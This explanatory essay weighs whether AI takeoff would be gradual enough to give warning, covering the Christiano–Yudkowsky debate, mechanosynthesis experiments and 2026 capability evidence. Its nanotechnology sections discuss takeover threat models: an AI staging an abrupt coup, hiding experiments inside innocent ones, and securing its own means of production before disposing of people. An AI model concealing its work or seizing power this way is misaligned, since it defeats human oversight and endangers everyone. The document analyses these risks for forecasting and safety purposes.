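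### Measuring takeoff by world output

Christiano proposes a measurable test for a slow takeoff, which is that world output doubles over four years before it doubles in one. He also expects an eight-year doubling before a two-year doubling. Alexander puts the present doubling time at about 25 years, or growth of roughly 3 percent a year, whereas doubling in four years takes about 19 percent a year. Christiano thinks output is a good indicator of AI's other large effects, including military advantages. He expects years, rather than months or decades, between AI that can produce 50 percent growth and AI that can produce 100 percent.

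"Slow" here is relative. AI Impacts notes that the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence*, reserved the word for takeoffs lasting decades or centuries.

A takeoff can pass Christiano's test and still feel sudden. A reply to the LessWrong post *A slow takeoff might still look fast* gives a simple case in which AI can replace human workers perfectly, so total output is the sum of human and AI output. AI output triples every year. The table shows this case with human output fixed at 100.

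| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth since the previous year |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 4 | 104 | 2% |
| −2 | 11 | 111 | 7% |
| −1 | 33 | 133 | 20% |
| 0 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 1 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

Output first doubles within a single year between years 0 and 1. It very nearly doubles over the four years before that, and ordinary growth in human output would make up the difference, so the takeoff counts as slow. Yet nothing looks unusual in year −3. People might explain away 7 percent growth as recovery from a slump. Growth of 20 percent would be unmistakable, but the figure for that year would be available at most a year before the one-year doubling began.

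Yudkowsky expected regulation to keep AI out of the growth figures, and he also argued that the test requires an oddly specific sequence of events. An AI would have to be general enough to double the world economy in four years without quickly leading to one that can end the world, and rivals would have to fail to develop anything deeper during those four years. He asked what sort of AI this would be, and why nobody would have built the more capable kind in the meantime.

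This is a fair challenge to the four-year figure. It weakens the idea of precursors less, since Christiano's argument allows the intermediate AI to improve itself as long as it takes a while. A takeoff can also count as fast by his definition without any jump in ability. While world output still takes decades to double, anyone who expects superintelligence within two or three years, and a one-year doubling of output soon afterwards, is predicting a fast takeoff. In 2022, according to Alexander, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave Christiano's slow version a 69 percent chance, about four points less than before the debate.

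A harder problem is that a smooth trend in AI capability doesn't show where the danger begins. Alexander imagines an AI whose IQ triples every year while people can measure it only vaguely. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, a minor journal reports some progress on a benchmark. In the year it goes from 66 to 200, society is transformed. Yudkowsky says that such trends would help us if we had watched the same thing happen on several other planets and knew at which points the surprises came.

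Christiano replied that Yudkowsky could name a measure he did care about, and Christiano would forecast gradual change in that too. Alexander's suggestions include the destructiveness of the worst weapon an AI has invented. For nanotechnology, the equivalent would be a measure of AI's skill at molecular design, which could improve without regulatory approval or any effect on incomes. Even if that measure rose gradually, the official in March would learn only that AI was getting better at designing molecular machines, not when it would be good enough.

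### What Christiano concedes

Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky about more than their argument suggests. In the 2022 essay he wrote that there is "not necessarily any 'fire alarm'". He thinks AI systems that could cause a catastrophe may exist soon, and he doubts that people will broadly agree about the danger until such systems pose a substantial risk every year. He expects weaker systems to do conspicuous things, but that doesn't mean he expects people to understand them.

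He also sees a good chance that the catastrophe would look like an abrupt coup, in which AI systems permanently disempower people who have little opportunity to resist. Armed robots under AI control might bring this forward, but he thinks by less than a year compared with a world that used AI only for research. If he is right, keeping AI away from weapons would delay the catastrophe only slightly.

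His most important concession is that he believes most people greatly overestimate how long AI will take to go from having a large impact on the world to making it unrecognisable. He expects this to take years rather than decades, and sees "a real chance that it's months". If it takes months, the transformed research that was supposed to alert the official might come only slightly before the nanotechnology. A three-month response could then use up most of the interval even if it began at once.

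A gradual takeoff might also make it harder to respond. Alexander ends with a commenter who finds Christiano's world potentially more frightening, because nobody in it can make a careful plan and assume the situation will stay the same until the plan is ready. An official who started planning in March around that month's AI systems might face quite different ones by June.

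## The case that building would take long enough to notice

Even if no weaker system had alerted anyone, and the official learned only in March that the AI could already produce the plan, several people who have worked on matter at the nanoscale would still expect the engineers to say that building it would take years. They think even a superintelligence would have to find out by experiment whether its machine worked, and would depend on laboratories where people order the supplies, run the microscopes and see the results.

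### Why the first attempt would probably fail

A critic of Yudkowsky argued in 2023 that an AI may learn far more than people do from the same data, but it can't learn from data that nobody has collected. Too little is known about how artificial nanomachines would interact with each other and their surroundings for anyone to design a self-copying one that works on the first try. The builder would need good laboratories to run precisely specified experiments, make prototypes and report in detail how each one failed. The critic concluded that an AI's operators could delay the technology by years, with minimal cooperation from the rest of the world.

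The slow stage would be making and testing the first parts. Engineers often design a circuit board that works the first time somebody assembles it, but they build it from chips that have been tested thoroughly and behave predictably within stated limits. Nanotechnology has no such catalogue of parts. Once it had one, later machines would come much faster, because designers could treat each part as a simple component, as chip designers do with a transistor after simulating its physics in detail.

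The AI might hide its experiments inside innocent ones. The critic considered this a serious possibility in the long run, but thought most of what the AI needed to learn would be too specific to nanomachines for unrelated experiments to reveal.

Or the AI might start from living cells, which already copy themselves. The critic replied that turning the cells into a network that could receive and act on its instructions would still be a large research project. This is the weakest of the replies, since it applies only to an AI that would use the cells to carry out its instructions.

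The remaining objection is that an AI could skip experiments by simulating everything, because physicists already know the relevant laws. One research group spent years simulating a molecular assembler before anyone tried to build a part of it.

### Ten months on diamond

In the early 2000s Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, two theorists who had taken up Drexler's ideas, started the Nanofactory Collaboration. They planned to demonstrate mechanosynthesis on diamond, then assemble complicated structures under programmed control, then do so with many tools in parallel. The last step was to build a factory that could make other things, including a copy of itself. They expected to complete the first three steps by 2023 and have commercial nanofactories by 2030.

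Nearly all the work was theoretical. One typical paper simulated a tool for placing a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. The tool was a small diamond-like cage that held the carbon by two germanium atoms. Tools can't grip anything at this scale, so this one had to carry the carbon on chemical bonds, bond it to the diamond, and then pull away. This would work only if the carbon detached from the tool rather than from the diamond.

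The simulation showed the carbon bonding readily to the diamond. But pulling the tool away and leaving the carbon behind took more energy than pulling it away with the carbon still attached. In the simulated trials, the tool took the carbon back four times out of five. A version with silicon in place of germanium failed every time. The researchers also found that two tools would fuse if their tips met.

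A later paper, based on a more advanced simulation, reported that the germanium tool left the carbon behind every time, whereas the earlier calculation gave a success rate of 20 percent for the same step. An AI attempting a one-shot build would have had to know which result to believe.

Only one experimental group joined the project. Its leader, Philip Moriarty of the University of Nottingham, had argued in 2004 that even this basic reaction was close to impossible in practice. He asked, for example, how anyone would find one tool with another. He still approved of the research and agreed to try. His group began in 2008, spent ten months on diamond, and obtained a few poor images.

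Moriarty's group was using an atomic force microscope, which scans a surface with a sharp tip. The image quality depends on the last few atoms of that tip. On silicon, an operator can restore a damaged tip by pressing it into the surface or applying a voltage pulse. Diamond is too hard for that, so the group had to move the tip to a metal sample, repair it there and bring it back. Good diamond surfaces were also laborious to prepare, whereas heating silicon to about 1,200 °C with an electric current leaves large flat areas. The group moved to silicon, where it used a tip to flip atoms mechanically between two positions.

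The group therefore never tested the simulations' results. The theorists had started with a perfect tool already in place above a perfect surface, and had left out the work of preparing the surface, keeping the tip in shape, and checking afterwards whether the carbon was there. An AI that had read the experimental literature would probably have expected trouble with tips, as Moriarty did. But to succeed on its first attempt, it would have to foresee every problem of this kind, including those nobody has met yet.

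### What happened next

In 2023 a computational physicist who reviewed this history judged the research largely inactive and guessed that nanofactories were at least sixty years away at the current pace. Moriarty told the reviewer that nobody had yet used a scanning probe to assemble even a rudimentary three-dimensional structure.

Both the imaging and the chemistry have since improved. *Atomic observation on diamond (001) surfaces with non-contact atomic force microscopy* (2024) reports images sharp enough to study individual defects in diamond. CBN Nano Technologies, the Ottawa company that made the eighteen-atom carbon pattern, has done mechanosynthesis on silicon, with Freitas and Merkle among its researchers.

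The company got around the problem of tips by, in effect, turning the microscope upside down. In *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025) describe using tall molecules standing on a surface as tips, while a flat-ended piece of silicon moves above them. After using up one molecule, the operators move to the next. The researchers removed a chosen hydrogen atom in 27 of 28 trials by bringing the two sides together with the voltage off.

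The carbon experiments then showed that calculated bond strengths may not predict whether a tool will deposit its atom. As the tool withdraws, either the germanium–carbon bond breaks and the carbon stays on the surface, or the carbon–silicon bond breaks and the tool keeps the carbon. Using small model molecules, Cowie and colleagues calculated strengths of 5.200 electronvolts (a unit for the energies of single atoms and bonds) for the germanium–carbon bond and 5.139 for the carbon–silicon bond. On these figures alone, one would have expected the slightly weaker carbon–silicon bond to break and the tool to keep its carbon. In the laboratory, however, the intended structure formed in 184 of 197 attempts. A fuller simulation, of the tool and the surface together, did reproduce the transfer of carbon to the surface.

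That success rate also depended on the surface, which the team had covered with hydrogen except at two prepared spots. *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* reports that on bare silicon, the same tool deposited its carbon in only 107 of 197 attempts and often pulled out a silicon atom instead. The team then replaced the tool's germanium atom with carbon and shortened its legs. The new tool removed a silicon atom in all 163 attempts, 100 of them at the temperature of liquid nitrogen.

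The chemists correctly predicted that this change would favour removing silicon, which counts against the idea that people can learn only by trial and error. But they still had to synthesise a new molecule and test it on a real surface to find out how well it would work.

A biographical note in *Frontiers of Longevity Science* traces the company back to Nanofactory Corporation, which was already at work in 2008 and was bought by the Canadian Bank Note Company in 2017. The first reports of adding and removing atoms in this way came about eighteen years after 2008. A superintelligence would presumably have made fewer mistakes, and much of the delay may have come from a lack of money or staff. But even at a hundred times the speed, the first few kinds of reaction would take about two months, and the assembler would still have to be built.

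The work was also easy to miss. In *Molecular Tools for Non-Planar Surface Chemistry* (2025), one of the company's scientists recalls that patent applications had replaced journal articles. The 2023 reviewer found almost nothing on the subject published after 2013, although the company had a laboratory, dozens of researchers and, by the time of its 2026 papers, support from the Canadian government. A slow build gives people something to notice, but even a specialist looking for it may not find it.

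### Why nobody can simply calculate the answer

The equation that governs electrons in molecules, Schrödinger's, is a century old. The difficulty is that electrons repel one another, so an exact calculation has to cover every combination of positions they might occupy. Suppose a computer divides each of the three dimensions of space into ten points. One electron then has a thousand possible positions, two have a million combinations, and *N* electrons have

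**10³ᴺ combinations**

One sodium atom and one chlorine atom, the basic unit of table salt, have 28 electrons in total. That makes 10⁸⁴ combinations, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A computer with a billion times more memory could handle only three more electrons.

Physicists therefore use approximations. The most popular, density functional theory, works with the density of electrons at each point instead of every combination of their positions. In its simpler forms, the computing time grows roughly as the cube of the number of electrons. For a more accurate method, it grows as the fourth power. If a simple calculation on a hundred electrons takes one minute on a small supercomputer, one on a thousand electrons would take about 17 hours.

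| Electrons | Simpler method | More accurate method |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 2 years |
| 10,000 | 2 years | 19,000 years |

Even the slower method makes errors. Physicists often test these methods on the band gap, a range of energies that electrons in a material can't have, which determines, for example, the colour of an LED. The simpler method can be wrong by a factor of two, and the slower one is still off by about 8 percent for diamond, one of the simplest crystals.

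Calculations of bond strength are usually more accurate than that, and they may need to be. Chemists generally regard an error of about 0.04 electronvolts as very good. The two bonds in the carbon experiment differed by 0.06 electronvolts, and a similar calculation for bare silicon gave a difference of only 0.03. The simplest forms of density functional theory also leave out the weak attractions between neighbouring molecules, on which many designs for nanomachines depend, though newer versions add an estimate of them.

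An AI could try to invent a better approximation and check it against slower calculations and published measurements. The head of a company trying to build Drexler's kind of nanotechnology doubts that this would be enough, because published results contain mistakes and a great many models might fit them equally well. The AI would then have no way to know which model to trust for a machine unlike anything in the data.

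In the same debate, another participant imagined ten thousand of the smartest scientists thinking for a billion years, with limited computing power and essentially no new experiments, and gave them perhaps a 40 percent chance of working out molecular nanotechnology. The company's head said they would have no chance, and compared the task to deducing how many fingers somebody is holding up behind their back.

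The comparison with fingers fits some of what a builder needs to know, such as which impurities are in a particular block of silicon, because no equation can supply that. But the behaviour of a fully specified molecule follows from known equations, and nobody has proved that computing a good enough approximation is infeasible. Yudkowsky has pointed out that people once expected even superintelligence to fail at protein folding, which much weaker AI has since largely solved.

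An AI could also choose designs that are easy to predict. When the Ottawa chemists exchanged germanium for carbon, the calculated difference between the two competing bonds rose from 0.03 electronvolts to 0.3, and the tool stopped leaving carbon behind. An AI that always kept such differences large could use a cruder simulation. It would probably still need experiments, but perhaps dozens where people would need thousands. The build time depends heavily on how many experiments the AI would need, which nobody knows.

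### Whether such machines are possible

The best-known objection to assemblers came from Richard Smalley, a chemist who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering football-shaped carbon molecules. In a published exchange with Drexler in 2003, he argued that controlling a reaction means controlling many atoms at once, and that the manipulators' "fingers" would be too fat to all fit and too sticky to let go of what they held. He thought anything that could do the job would have to closely resemble an enzyme, one of the proteins that speed up reactions in cells. Drexler replied that he had never proposed a finger for each atom. He said a tool would bring a reactive group of atoms to the right place, and geometry and energy would determine what happened there.

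*Mechanosynthesis* argues that the recent experiments support Drexler, and that Smalley's "fat fingers" and "sticky fingers" are design problems. That seems right for the few reactions anyone has tried. Smalley still identified a real difficulty. The carbon-placing tool failed four times in five because it was too sticky. Each reaction also changes the Ottawa tools, so an assembler would need a way to reload them.

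Other critics argue that living cells are already close to the physical limits for self-copying machines. A machine that makes its own parts has to select particular molecules and make them react, and they say only flexible molecules such as enzymes can do that. At ordinary temperatures, flexible molecules shake too much to place an atom precisely. A vacuum inside something the size of a cell would leak, and keeping it pumped out would take too much energy. A nanomachine would therefore end up containing water, enzymes and everything else a cell has, and its mechanical arms would add nothing useful.

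Defenders answer that stiff machinery wouldn't need enzymes, and that *Nanosystems* includes a design for a tiny vacuum pump. One said that none of these objections ruled out people building such a machine in under five hundred years, given good research practices, good software and perhaps some specialised AI tools.

The Ottawa experiments take place in a near-perfect vacuum at −196 °C or colder. They make a factory in a sealed chamber more plausible, but they can't settle whether a machine could copy itself in the open, which is mainly what the critics were describing and what people fear most. Such a factory might make machines that survive outside it, just as chip factories make chips that work outside the clean room, but it would be much harder for those machines to copy themselves there.

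Yudkowsky thinks biology is far from the limit of what is physically possible. Weak forces, like those behind static cling, hold folded proteins in shape, whereas strong bonds run all the way through a diamond. He argues that evolution missed the stronger designs because it works by small changes, each of which has to be useful by itself. A wheel and a bearing are useless without each other. An engineer can design both at once, but Yudkowsky knew of only three cases in which evolution had produced a freely rotating wheel.

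Yudkowsky concedes that individual bonds in bone are about as strong as those in diamond, and that bone is weaker mostly because its structure is irregular. A physicist replied that the best conceivable carbon composite would be less than ten times as strong as the toughest biological materials. Diamond also shatters more easily than bone. Yudkowsky may well be right that machines stronger than cells are possible, but we can infer very little from that about how many experiments it would take to build one.

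### How far off it looked in 2022

Ben Snodin, then a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, made one of the few attempts to estimate whether and when advanced nanotechnology might arrive. He gave a 20 to 70 percent chance that nanoscale machinery could, in principle, assemble small molecules into a wide range of cheap, high-performance products. If it could, his median date for the technology's arrival was 2110. He guessed that people had made about a tenth of the necessary progress in 35 years. He called these figures rough and unstable.

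He put the chance of its arriving by 2040 at 4 to 5 percent. Of that, 1 to 2 points were for its arriving without help from transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. The rest came from a short calculation:

**16% (transformative AI by 2040) × 50% (nanotechnology is possible) × 40% (AI then develops it by 2040) ≈ 3%**

The 16 percent figure now looks much too low. Raising it to 80 percent and leaving the other two figures unchanged would make the answer 16 percent. The 40 percent might have to rise too, since AI that arrived early would have more years to do the work.

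Snodin expected a long period of development with clear warning signs. He thought the field would probably come to look like AI research today, with companies and universities working in public. Even if a government ran a secret project, he expected informed people to notice that the relevant scientists had stopped publishing. The Canadian Bank Note project supports this to some extent, because he knew enough to list it when it was publishing very little.

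But he also named three ways he could be wrong. Weaker AI might greatly accelerate the research, transformative AI might arrive, after which "all bets are off", or work with scanning probes, the method the Ottawa team uses, might progress unexpectedly quickly. His assessment is therefore good evidence that people would notice a build run at human speed, but much weaker evidence that they would notice one run by superintelligence.

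Forecasts of when nanotechnology would arrive have usually been too early. In 1995 Drexler suggested about 2015, and in 1999 Yudkowsky guessed 2010 at the latest. This is a reason to distrust short estimates, although those forecasts all concerned work by people rather than by AI.

### Where the argument stops

The critic of 2023 expected the one-shot argument to hold for at least several more years, but listed developments that could weaken it over the following decades. Factories might become able to make complicated new machines without being refitted. Robots might become good enough to run laboratories without people. Research on nanomachines might fill in the missing data, as the Ottawa experiments have begun to do, and biologists might gain finer control over cells. Quantum computers might simulate molecules that ordinary computers can't, though the critic doubted this would greatly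 reduce the number of experiments needed.

Automated laboratories matter most here, because the argument relies on people being present in the laboratory. One defender of fast development thought that a million superintelligences, with an obedient nation working for them, might build an automated laboratory in less than a year and would need no more than a few years. A year seems long enough for a three-month response, provided someone outside that nation notices, since a nation that obeys the AI is unlikely to raise the alarm.

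The argument also applies only to new kinds of machine. Its 2023 proponent thought there were probably much easier ways to kill people, using technology that needs far less new science. But the proponent argued, much as Byrnes's critic did, that an AI that used them would lose the people who keep it running. Yudkowsky agrees that an AI needs its own means of production before it can safely dispose of people, which is why nanotechnology is so prominent in his scenario. He doesn't think the AI has to begin with diamond, though. He has suggested that it could repurpose algae, and starting with a working cell leaves far fewer parts to invent.

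## Has AI ability grown gradually enough to give notice?

However long dangerous nanotechnology takes to build, people would have more time if they anticipated the AI that could design it. Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed in 2021 about whether they would, and there are now five more years of evidence. Some of it seems to fit Christiano's forecast and some Yudkowsky's, depending largely on what one measures and who measures it.

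### From a line of code to most of it

Programming is the best evidence for Christiano's view. In 2021 the first widely used AI coding assistants suggested a line or two at a time. By autumn 2026 AI wrote more than 75 percent of the production code at Google DeepMind, according to Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), which the Russian technology site iXBT summarised in *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026). People still had to correct about 88 percent of the changes. The share that programmers handed over entirely to an AI agent rose from 7.5 percent in April to 11.9 percent in September.

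Anthropic's revenue rose too. The company, which makes the Claude models, took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI #190*. Its revenue in the same quarter of 2025 was $1.4 billion, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). The growth rates in the Fortune article imply revenue of about $5 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $12 billion in the second, more than doubling in three months. In April, the forecasters Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that coding agents had "exploded in usefulness and popularity".

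An attentive observer therefore had years of notice that AI was learning to program, though much of the commercial effect came within a few months. Programming is also a favorable example for Christiano's view, because a software company doesn't need anyone's approval to use AI. Yudkowsky's point that rules hold back visible effects applies much more to medicine or transport.

### Longer and longer tasks

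METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, has the best-known measure of gradual growth. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to an AI. The AI's 50 percent time horizon is how long a task takes skilled people when the AI should succeed at it half the time. METR (2026) found that the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. By April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues estimated the current doubling time at four to four and a half months.

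METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. In May 2026, when it added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours, or about two working days, were unreliable because it was running out of suitable tasks and had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

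In November METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, say that abilities relevant to AI R&D are also becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially, but that judgement lags behind. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful.

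AI ability can grow smoothly and still give less notice than people expect. Going from two-hour tasks to 160-hour tasks, about a month's work, takes 6.3 doublings. That would take 44 months at the old rate, but only 25 if task length doubled every four months. Someone who planned around the old rate would have about a year and a half less to prepare than they expected.

Equal steps on METR's graph may also differ in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent under different assumptions, but that a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by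 a factor of 2.3. The horizons, which bear on what an AI can do now, are therefore less certain than the doubling time.

Agents' performance on real work has also lagged behind their test results. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 percent. So in October, agents still failed at more than half of these tasks, which are far shorter than 16 hours. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap between results like these and the forecasts based on METR's graph is widening. If so, forecasters may be expecting dangerous design ability too early. But both of OpenAI's success rates at least doubled in seven months.

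### From under 1 percent to 70 in eight months

The strongest example of a sudden rise in a test score is ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like puzzles without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the aim. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, people could solve every puzzle and the best models scored under 1 percent. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 percent.

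Someone who followed only that test had at most eight months' notice, and the score at the start of that period was no indication of what was coming. The record on the earlier version, ARC-AGI-2, covers a longer period. OpenAI's o3 scored 3 percent on it in May 2025, and Astra scored 95.8 percent eighteen months later.

Test scores can jump even when the ability they measure improves gradually. Suppose a puzzle takes twenty correct moves in a row and a single mistake loses it. A model that gets each move right 79 percent of the time will solve fewer than one puzzle in a hundred. At 90 percent it will solve about 12 in a hundred, and at 98 percent about 67. Someone would have to track mistakes per move, not just solved puzzles, to see the improvement coming.

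This is a good reason to doubt that a jump in a score means a jump in intelligence, but it isn't very reassuring about nanotechnology. Building a molecular machine also takes a long series of steps that all have to work, so an AI that made steadily fewer mistakes might go from useless plans to workable ones just as abruptly.

### The Olympiad wager and the proofs of 2026

Christiano and Yudkowsky did find one event to bet on in 2021: whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils, by the end of 2025. Yudkowsky gave this at least a 16 percent chance. Christiano started below 4 percent and settled on 8. In July 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores, so Yudkowsky won.

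Yudkowsky had still thought the event unlikely, but he gave it twice the probability that Christiano did, so somebody who had trusted them equally should now favour Yudkowsky by two to one. With Christiano's opening figure, the odds would be four to one. Christiano had calculated at the time that such bets settle disagreements slowly. If he gave 4 percent to each of eight events and Yudkowsky gave 12 percent, and none happened, the odds would shift towards Christiano by only a factor of two. If one happened, they would shift towards Yudkowsky by a factor of about one and a half.

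The wager was also about mathematics rather than takeoff, and Christiano had said that AI could win a gold medal well before it had a massive effect on the economy. There had been a precursor too, since Google DeepMind's systems had finished one point short of gold in 2024.

The results of autumn 2026 were far more important. OpenAI released solutions to hundreds of mathematical problems in early October. *The Mathocalypse* (2026), by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, recounts that the company released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture on 6 October. The conjecture concerns how closely computers can approximate the answers to hard problems. In November Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Mowshowitz's *AI #196* notes that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million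 lines to 76,000.

Christiano, who had expected smooth progress, said that October's advances in mathematics surpassed those of the previous decade. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that he called them "an extremely alarming warning shot" for many people. He asked what would happen if machine learning advanced in the same way. He thinks the two fields are similar, although machine learning is messier and depends more on computing power.

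An attentive observer could have known for two years that AI was getting good at mathematics and still have been astonished in October. The one late hint was an OpenAI statement of 8 September on the Navier–Stokes problem, another famous open question (listed in The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI's Next Leap*). Individual results came with almost no notice. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) says that the company's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem about waves, on 18 October. OpenAI had a computer-checked version of the proof the next day and published both on 26 October.

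On 23 November Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of the best-known open problem in computer science, P versus NP, as Aaronson describes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The timing fits Christiano's view, because two companies reaching the same result almost simultaneously looks more like a close race than like one strange prototype far ahead of the rest.

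### What outsiders could see

Google DeepMind tracks its Gemini models with an internal index built from 92 tests. The index rose by 0.091 points a month before April 2026 and by 0.118 afterwards, but the difference was not statistically significant. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more investment and computing power. In October the company therefore reported that AI doing research had not significantly accelerated progress. Yet its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said at the end of November that self-improvement was driving the latest leap in ability (Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*). He may have meant newer models, but outsiders can't easily tell.

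METR investigated Anthropic for eleven weeks and found that the company's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* adds that METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and none of it to faster growth in training compute.

The models behind the latest progress were unreleased. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at public models could reasonably have seen one step up, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise an unchanged pace. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also gave readers only part of the evidence. It says that Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

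The speed of Anthropic's progress surprised the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that follows such evidence closely. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that the group's forecasts hadn't changed much. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculated from METR's report that AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive model had put the chance of that below 4 percent. Anthropic's staff had seen the acceleration build gradually, but people outside the company learned of it all at once.

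### Whether software could speed up by itself

A takeoff that needed new chip factories would give people time, but some progress needs no new chips. Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI, estimates in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that computing power for training grows about 4.5-fold a year. Better algorithms add a factor of three, and improvements after training add roughly another three, for a combined gain of about 40-fold a year. Without any growth in computing power, the two software factors would still give a ninefold gain each year.

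Researchers had more and more chips for their experiments while those gains were made, so the gains don't show what would happen if the supply of chips stopped growing. Tom Davidson of Forethought studies whether software progress could accelerate anyway once AI does the research. The answer depends on *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles.

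Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When its software becomes twice as efficient, those chips can do twice as much research. But the next doubling of efficiency requires the total effort to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*). Dividing the extra work by the extra speed gives:

**length of next doubling = length of last doubling × 2^(1/*r* − 1)**

The table starts from a first doubling that takes six months. The figures are illustrative.

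| *r* | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 6 months | 7.1 months | 8.5 months | 10.1 months |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 2 | 6 months | 4.2 months | 3 months | 2.1 months |

When *r* is above 1, progress speeds up until something else limits it. This is much like the threshold in Fermi's pile, although an *r* only slightly above 1 would produce a gentle acceleration. Lifland and colleagues report that in a simple model of Davidson's, superintelligence arrives in about a year if software progress feeds on itself this way.

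The calculation leaves out experiments that need more chips than the AI has, and those could slow overall progress. METR saw no sign of serious bottlenecks at Anthropic, but it studied a company where people still directed the research and the stock of chips wasn't fixed. Its finding makes a software-only acceleration more believable but doesn't show how far it would go.

### How long the interval might be

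Lifland and colleagues now expect that in 2027 AI will become able to replace the best human AI researchers, unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Mowshowitz reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Lifland's own median forecast for AI replacing those researchers had been about 2030.

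Christiano has moved in the same direction. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Paul Christiano* (2026), that on the current path there was about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year. Superintelligence arriving that soon would probably be a fast takeoff by his own definition. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he says recent months look roughly as one might expect shortly before something really bad happens.

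Ege Erdil, a researcher who expects slower change, gives about a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation is 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts that chance above 50 percent. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), the two agree that the difference isn't huge, and that even Erdil's figure is high enough that a plan is needed.

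Ajeya Cotra estimates that molecular nanotechnology would take a year or two, counting from when a vast population of superhuman AI systems is at work. If those systems existed by the end of 2027, nanotechnology would arrive in 2028 or 2029. Using Erdil's median date instead, it would arrive in the early 2040s.

Snodin's rough median for advanced nanotechnology is 2110, which is 84 years away, so the interval Cotra forecasts requires that work to go about 40 to 80 times faster. Forethought expects AI to fit a century of technological progress into less than a decade, a speed-up of at least ten times. At ten times the speed, the same work would take more than eight years. Forethought also expects less acceleration in fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments.

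Epoch AI wants engineering estimates in place of such guesses, but could think of only one public example, Damon Binder's design for a minimal solar power system. Binder found that an economy with plenty of robot labour could double the system's size in weeks. Solar panels already work, though, and an estimate for assemblers would also have to include the time needed to invent them.

### Scores and physical things

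In mathematics, design and execution are almost the same thing, because once an AI has written a correct proof, all that remains is for a computer to check it. The 2026 results are therefore good evidence that the ability to produce a plan can arrive suddenly, but hardly any evidence that a device would soon follow. As late as November 2026, Erdil forecast that in the next year AI would control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed.

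Ease of checking also affects which abilities improve first. Epoch AI found recent acceleration on three measures, mainly of programming and mathematics, where a computer can mark the answers and developers can train on millions of them. Developers can't check the design of an assembler that way. Protein design is easier to check than most physical work because a laboratory can test many small designs at once, but a protein that binds its target would be only one part of an assembler.

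The strongest evidence for Yudkowsky's view would be a molecular design test on which models went from near zero to near perfect between one release and the next, while laboratories kept producing new devices at their usual pace. Christiano's view would be supported by a year or more in which AI visibly sped up physical research, and in which its simple molecular machines worked before its complicated ones did. Outsiders might have trouble telling these apart. If a company kept two years of intermediate models to itself and then released the last one, its engineers would have seen the gradual progress Christiano expects, but it would look like a sudden jump to everyone else.

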